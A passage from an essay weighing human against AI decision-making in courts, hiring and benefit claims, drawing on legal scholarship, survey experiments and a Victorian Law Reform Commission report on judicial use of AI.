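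The more AI outperforms people, the greater the loss from not using it. A strict standard makes more sense as a condition for continued use than for initial approval. For example, the developer could have two years to reduce errors from 8 to 5.

### Better, or just different?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi attack what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that people often decide badly and that machines can do better. They accept the first claim but object that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so human and machine decisions are not directly comparable. They focus on decisions that seriously affect people, such as sentencing, hiring and university admission.

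Results can be compared even when methods differ. Trains and cars work differently, but a commuter can still find out which is late more often. So the critics' case depends on the particular ways in which they think machines decide worse.

One objection to AI is that machines favor whatever is easy to count. A law school's algorithm might select applicants who are predicted to pass the bar exam and earn a high salary. It could reject someone who would have passed on the second attempt, or who wanted a law degree to become a journalist.

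This was a fair description of a risk score based on age and criminal history, but it fits current AI less well. Language models can read essays, references and interview transcripts. Avery and colleagues interpret their hiring experiment as a sign that AI captures soft skills that human recruiters overlook. But the objection still applies to the goal, because someone has to choose what the system predicts, and they will probably choose something they have data on. A model could read an applicant's essay perceptively and use it only to estimate their salary. An admissions office under pressure to rise in the rankings might do the same without any AI.

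Solove and Matsumi also argue that machines lack moral judgment. An algorithm can estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime, but it can't settle how much that risk should add to the sentence. They think machines lack the emotions that help people see what matters in such a decision.

Language models now give fluent answers to moral questions. In Isaac Kohane's study of a woman with anorexia who refused a feeding tube, each model had its own consistent leaning. Chief Justice Gageler of the High Court of Australia has said that a model trained on law reports could produce something like a well-reasoned judgment of his court, now or within two years. The claim that machines can't produce moral judgments is therefore out of date. They may well feel nothing when they do. To test whether that makes the judgments worse, researchers could ask people to rate human and AI decisions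 without knowing which is which.

Such a test wouldn't show who should choose between competing values. Solove and Matsumi's best point is that a prison sentence has no correct length in the way a diagnosis has a correct answer. The length depends on what punishment is for, and people disagree about that. It therefore makes little sense to argue that machines should do the sentencing because judges are inaccurate, since neither can be checked against a correct answer.

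People can still be inconsistent where there is no answer key. Solove and Matsumi partly defend this, saying that inconsistent decisions may reflect real disagreement in society and that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. The second claim is true in some settings. Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of rejecting her unfairly. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her unfairly is about 6 in a million. If they all use the same AI tool, and it has a 30% chance of rejecting her unfairly, that chance is 30%. The average number of unfair rejections is three in both cases.

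Inconsistent human decisions protect someone who has ten chances, but a defendant is sentenced once and gains nothing if another judge would have been more lenient.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that government already runs on algorithms, namely those in officials' brains and in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. These human algorithms often fail, and outsiders can't easily see how they work. Coglianese and Lai ask whether human or digital algorithms will work better.

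This is a useful corrective to Solove and Matsumi, who often describe the human decision-maker as flexible and compassionate. Many real ones fill in forms under time pressure. The bail judges did not consider defendants' life stories in their five-minute hearings. But calling both an agency and a neural network "algorithms" doesn't make them alike in every way that matters. Voters can replace the people who wrote an agency's rules, and an official can notice that a rule is producing absurd results and complain.

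In practice the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case and to adopt a digital system only if it would demonstrably improve on the status quo. Under that test, poor human performance is not enough to justify adopting one.

### The order of comparison

Reminders of human weakness can still change people's minds about AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research on public-sector hiring in which Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination by human recruiters and by AI, in random order. The comparison made AI look better whichever came first, although respondents had learned nothing about how any particular system performed.

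Some of this may be sensible, since a person who worries about biased software and then remembers that recruiters can be biased too has corrected an oversight. But the order of two questions can't affect how much a system discriminates. Stoeckel warns, in the University of Exeter's other account of the study, that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasize human failings instead of showing that their system is fair. The study covered only hiring, and it measured expectations of discrimination, not reactions to an actual rejection.

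### The price of a human decider

Some reasons for keeping human decision-makers hold even if they are less accurate than an AI system. Poor human performance doesn't refute these reasons, but it means that acting on them leads to more wrong decisions. Suppose a tribunal gets 120 of every 1,000 benefit claims wrong, and an AI system would get 80 wrong. Keeping the tribunal would mean 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. If both got 80 wrong, even a modest reason for preferring people would be enough to justify keeping the tribunal.

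A defender of the tribunal has to show that what people provide is worth 40 errors, and that there is no way to get it with fewer.

**Accountability.** In October 2026 the doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued that a doctor's lasting role is to be accountable for decisions. Rodman helped lead the emergency-room study of OpenAI's o1. Both accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they think a person must answer for that choice. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their commentary.

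Part of their argument is really about the quality of decisions. They say that doctors who will have to answer for the result, and who expect to see the patient again, weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That may be true, but they won't always decide better, because fear of blame could also lead a doctor to order needless tests. Zerilli and colleagues make the sharper point that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them to act badly, and a machine doesn't have such motives, although the company that sells it does.

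The other part doesn't depend on accuracy. When treatment goes wrong, someone should explain what happened and bear the consequences, but that person doesn't have to be the one who made the decision. A hospital's director could answer for an AI system the hospital chose, as an airline answers for its autopilot. Patients would lose something, because the director has never met them, but they would avoid the extra errors.

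According to Parsons and Rodman, a clinician who signs off on a decision owns it only if they still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who approves an AI system's plan without reading it has a stake, since they may be blamed, but hasn't done any reasoning.

A person whose claim fails may mind less if someone listened to them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites research in which people saw a procedure as fairer when they had a chance to speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision, so this benefit can't come from correcting mistakes.

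An AI system could listen for as long as anyone wanted to talk, but people disagree about whether that counts as being heard. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people generally saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. A hearing narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances people thought the AI proceedings were no less fair. The gap seemed to come more from a belief that human judges are accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether a machine had let the litigant speak. If so, part of the apparent wish to be heard by a person is a belief about accuracy, which could change with the evidence.

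If claimants really want to be heard by a person, a tribunal could have someone listen to them and record what they say before an AI system decides. This would take staff time but need not make the decisions less accurate. Having an official only sign the AI system's decision would not be enough, because the official would not have heard the claimant.

Wang and colleagues tested whether people want appeals only because appeals correct mistakes. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what applicants could do about a rejection, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

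| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
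| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that people valued a review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%, and could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points. People who cared only about mistakes should have valued the review about three times as much in the worse system. For example, if a review corrected half of all wrongful rejections, it would rescue 15 of every 100 qualified applicants in the worse system and 5 in the better one. Wang and colleagues think applicants probably value the right to a review partly for its own sake.

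That reading is reasonable, but there are others. Participants weren't told how well the review worked, and they spent only about five minutes on the whole survey, so many may have just counted the attractive features. Human involvement didn't pass the same test, so its value may depend on the error rate. Wang and colleagues also caution that the figures in the table are not exchange rates, so they don't show that an applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 in return for a human decider.

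Contestability leads to far fewer errors than having people decide everything. Suppose all 80 of the AI system's errors in the benefits example are wrongful refusals. Sixty of these claimants appeal, along with 40 whom the system rightly refused, and a human reviewer gets 80% of both groups right. The reviewer corrects 48 errors and introduces 8, which leaves 40, a third as many as when the tribunal decides every claim. Claimants also get a real chance to object. A reviewer who always upheld the AI system would correct no errors and give claimants no such chance.

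**Respect.** Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that AI should never displace human judges. He thinks a judge must be able to empathize with people and "their failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. His reason seems to be that a person who may go to prison should face someone who knows what it is like to be a person.

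Of all the reasons for a human decider, respect depends least on accuracy, and no evidence about error rates could refute it. But choosing a human judge harms the people whose cases that judge gets wrong and an AI judge would have got right. It would be odd to tell an innocent prisoner that the court, out of respect, chose the procedure more likely to convict them. I don't think this settles the matter, since people accept some risk of error for the sake of other rights, but it does limit how large an accuracy gap respect can justify.

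A court could let people choose between a human and an AI. In the Philippine hiring experiment, 78% of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. But in a criminal trial, victims and the public also have an interest in the right result, so the defendant's preference can't be the only one that counts.

Sumption adds that judges need impressions as well as moral and emotional responses. An impression that a witness is honest is worth very little. A moral response to facts the court has already established is a different ability, which experiments on lie detection don't test. But a judge who signs an AI system's ruling without thinking about the defendant has shown them no empathy.

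Sumption also predicts that people will be less willing to accept adverse decisions from a machine than from a human. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a general tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms usually outperform them. Courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, so this preference matters even when it rests on a mistake. It could fade, though, as people get used to AI.

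Public acceptance is the only reason for requiring a human decision-maker that might be met by a human who merely signs off. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some decisions came from a human, some from an algorithm, and some from a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The last arrangement eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation, although in some groups of participants it only reduced the gap.

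A court could therefore gain the public's trust with a judge who hardly looks at the file. This is worrying because such a judge would catch few errors, and the trust might collapse after a scandal. Sumption demands that courts be open about their use of AI. That would help, but it may not be enough if people are content with minimal scrutiny from the judge.

### The Victorian proposal

All of these reasons appear in a report by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises on the law in the Australian state of Victoria. The report, tabled in February 2026, recommends guidelines that prohibit judges from using AI to make decisions. Everyone who commented on this prohibition supported it. Judges could still use AI for support tasks such as searching case law or preparing a chronology (Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*).

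Some of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's reasons depend on how well AI performs, including errors, bias and people's tendency to defer to a machine. These reasons support a ban only if judges do better. The Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* reports a related point from Victoria's Supreme Court, which asked the Commission during the consultation to also consider the risks of not adopting AI, including existing human error and bias.

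Other objections to AI in court would apply even if the system got a perfect test score. A company that supplies a court's AI system could influence rulings through its design, and a foreign state might interfere with it. A system that learns from past judgments may also repeat them when the law ought to change. A court could reduce the risk of outside influence by controlling its own system, but having a judge sign the rulings would not reduce either risk.

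The Victorian Law Reform Commission thinks courts may wish to consider AI-assisted online resolution for some matters, perhaps including small consumer disputes, if developers sufficiently reduce inaccuracy, bias and opacity. This makes sense if one compares what people would give up in different kinds of cases. Someone arguing over a faulty washing machine probably cares more about a quick and correct answer than about a judge's empathy. The case for a human judge is much stronger when someone's freedom is at stake, and most of those consulted thought the ethical objections to AI judges would remain even if the technology improved.

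The Supreme Court of Victoria has since issued its own guidelines for judges. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that Chief Justice Niall said AI should aid judicial decision-making, not replace it. Judges must still consider each matter and exercise their own judgment.

A judge who merely approved an AI system's answer would break these rules, but this may be hard to detect. The Commission wants judges to "turn their minds" to the evidence and submissions. It cites a Victorian case, *DPP v Harika*, in which the court said that the way to find out whether a judge has done this is to read the judge's reasons. That test was sensible when only someone who had thought about a case could write convincing reasons. If Gageler is right about what language models can write, convincing reasons are now much weaker evidence of thought. The Commission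 would not require judges to disclose supportive uses of AI in individual cases, so readers may have no other clue. A judge's questions at the hearing might be better evidence, though an AI system could suggest those too.
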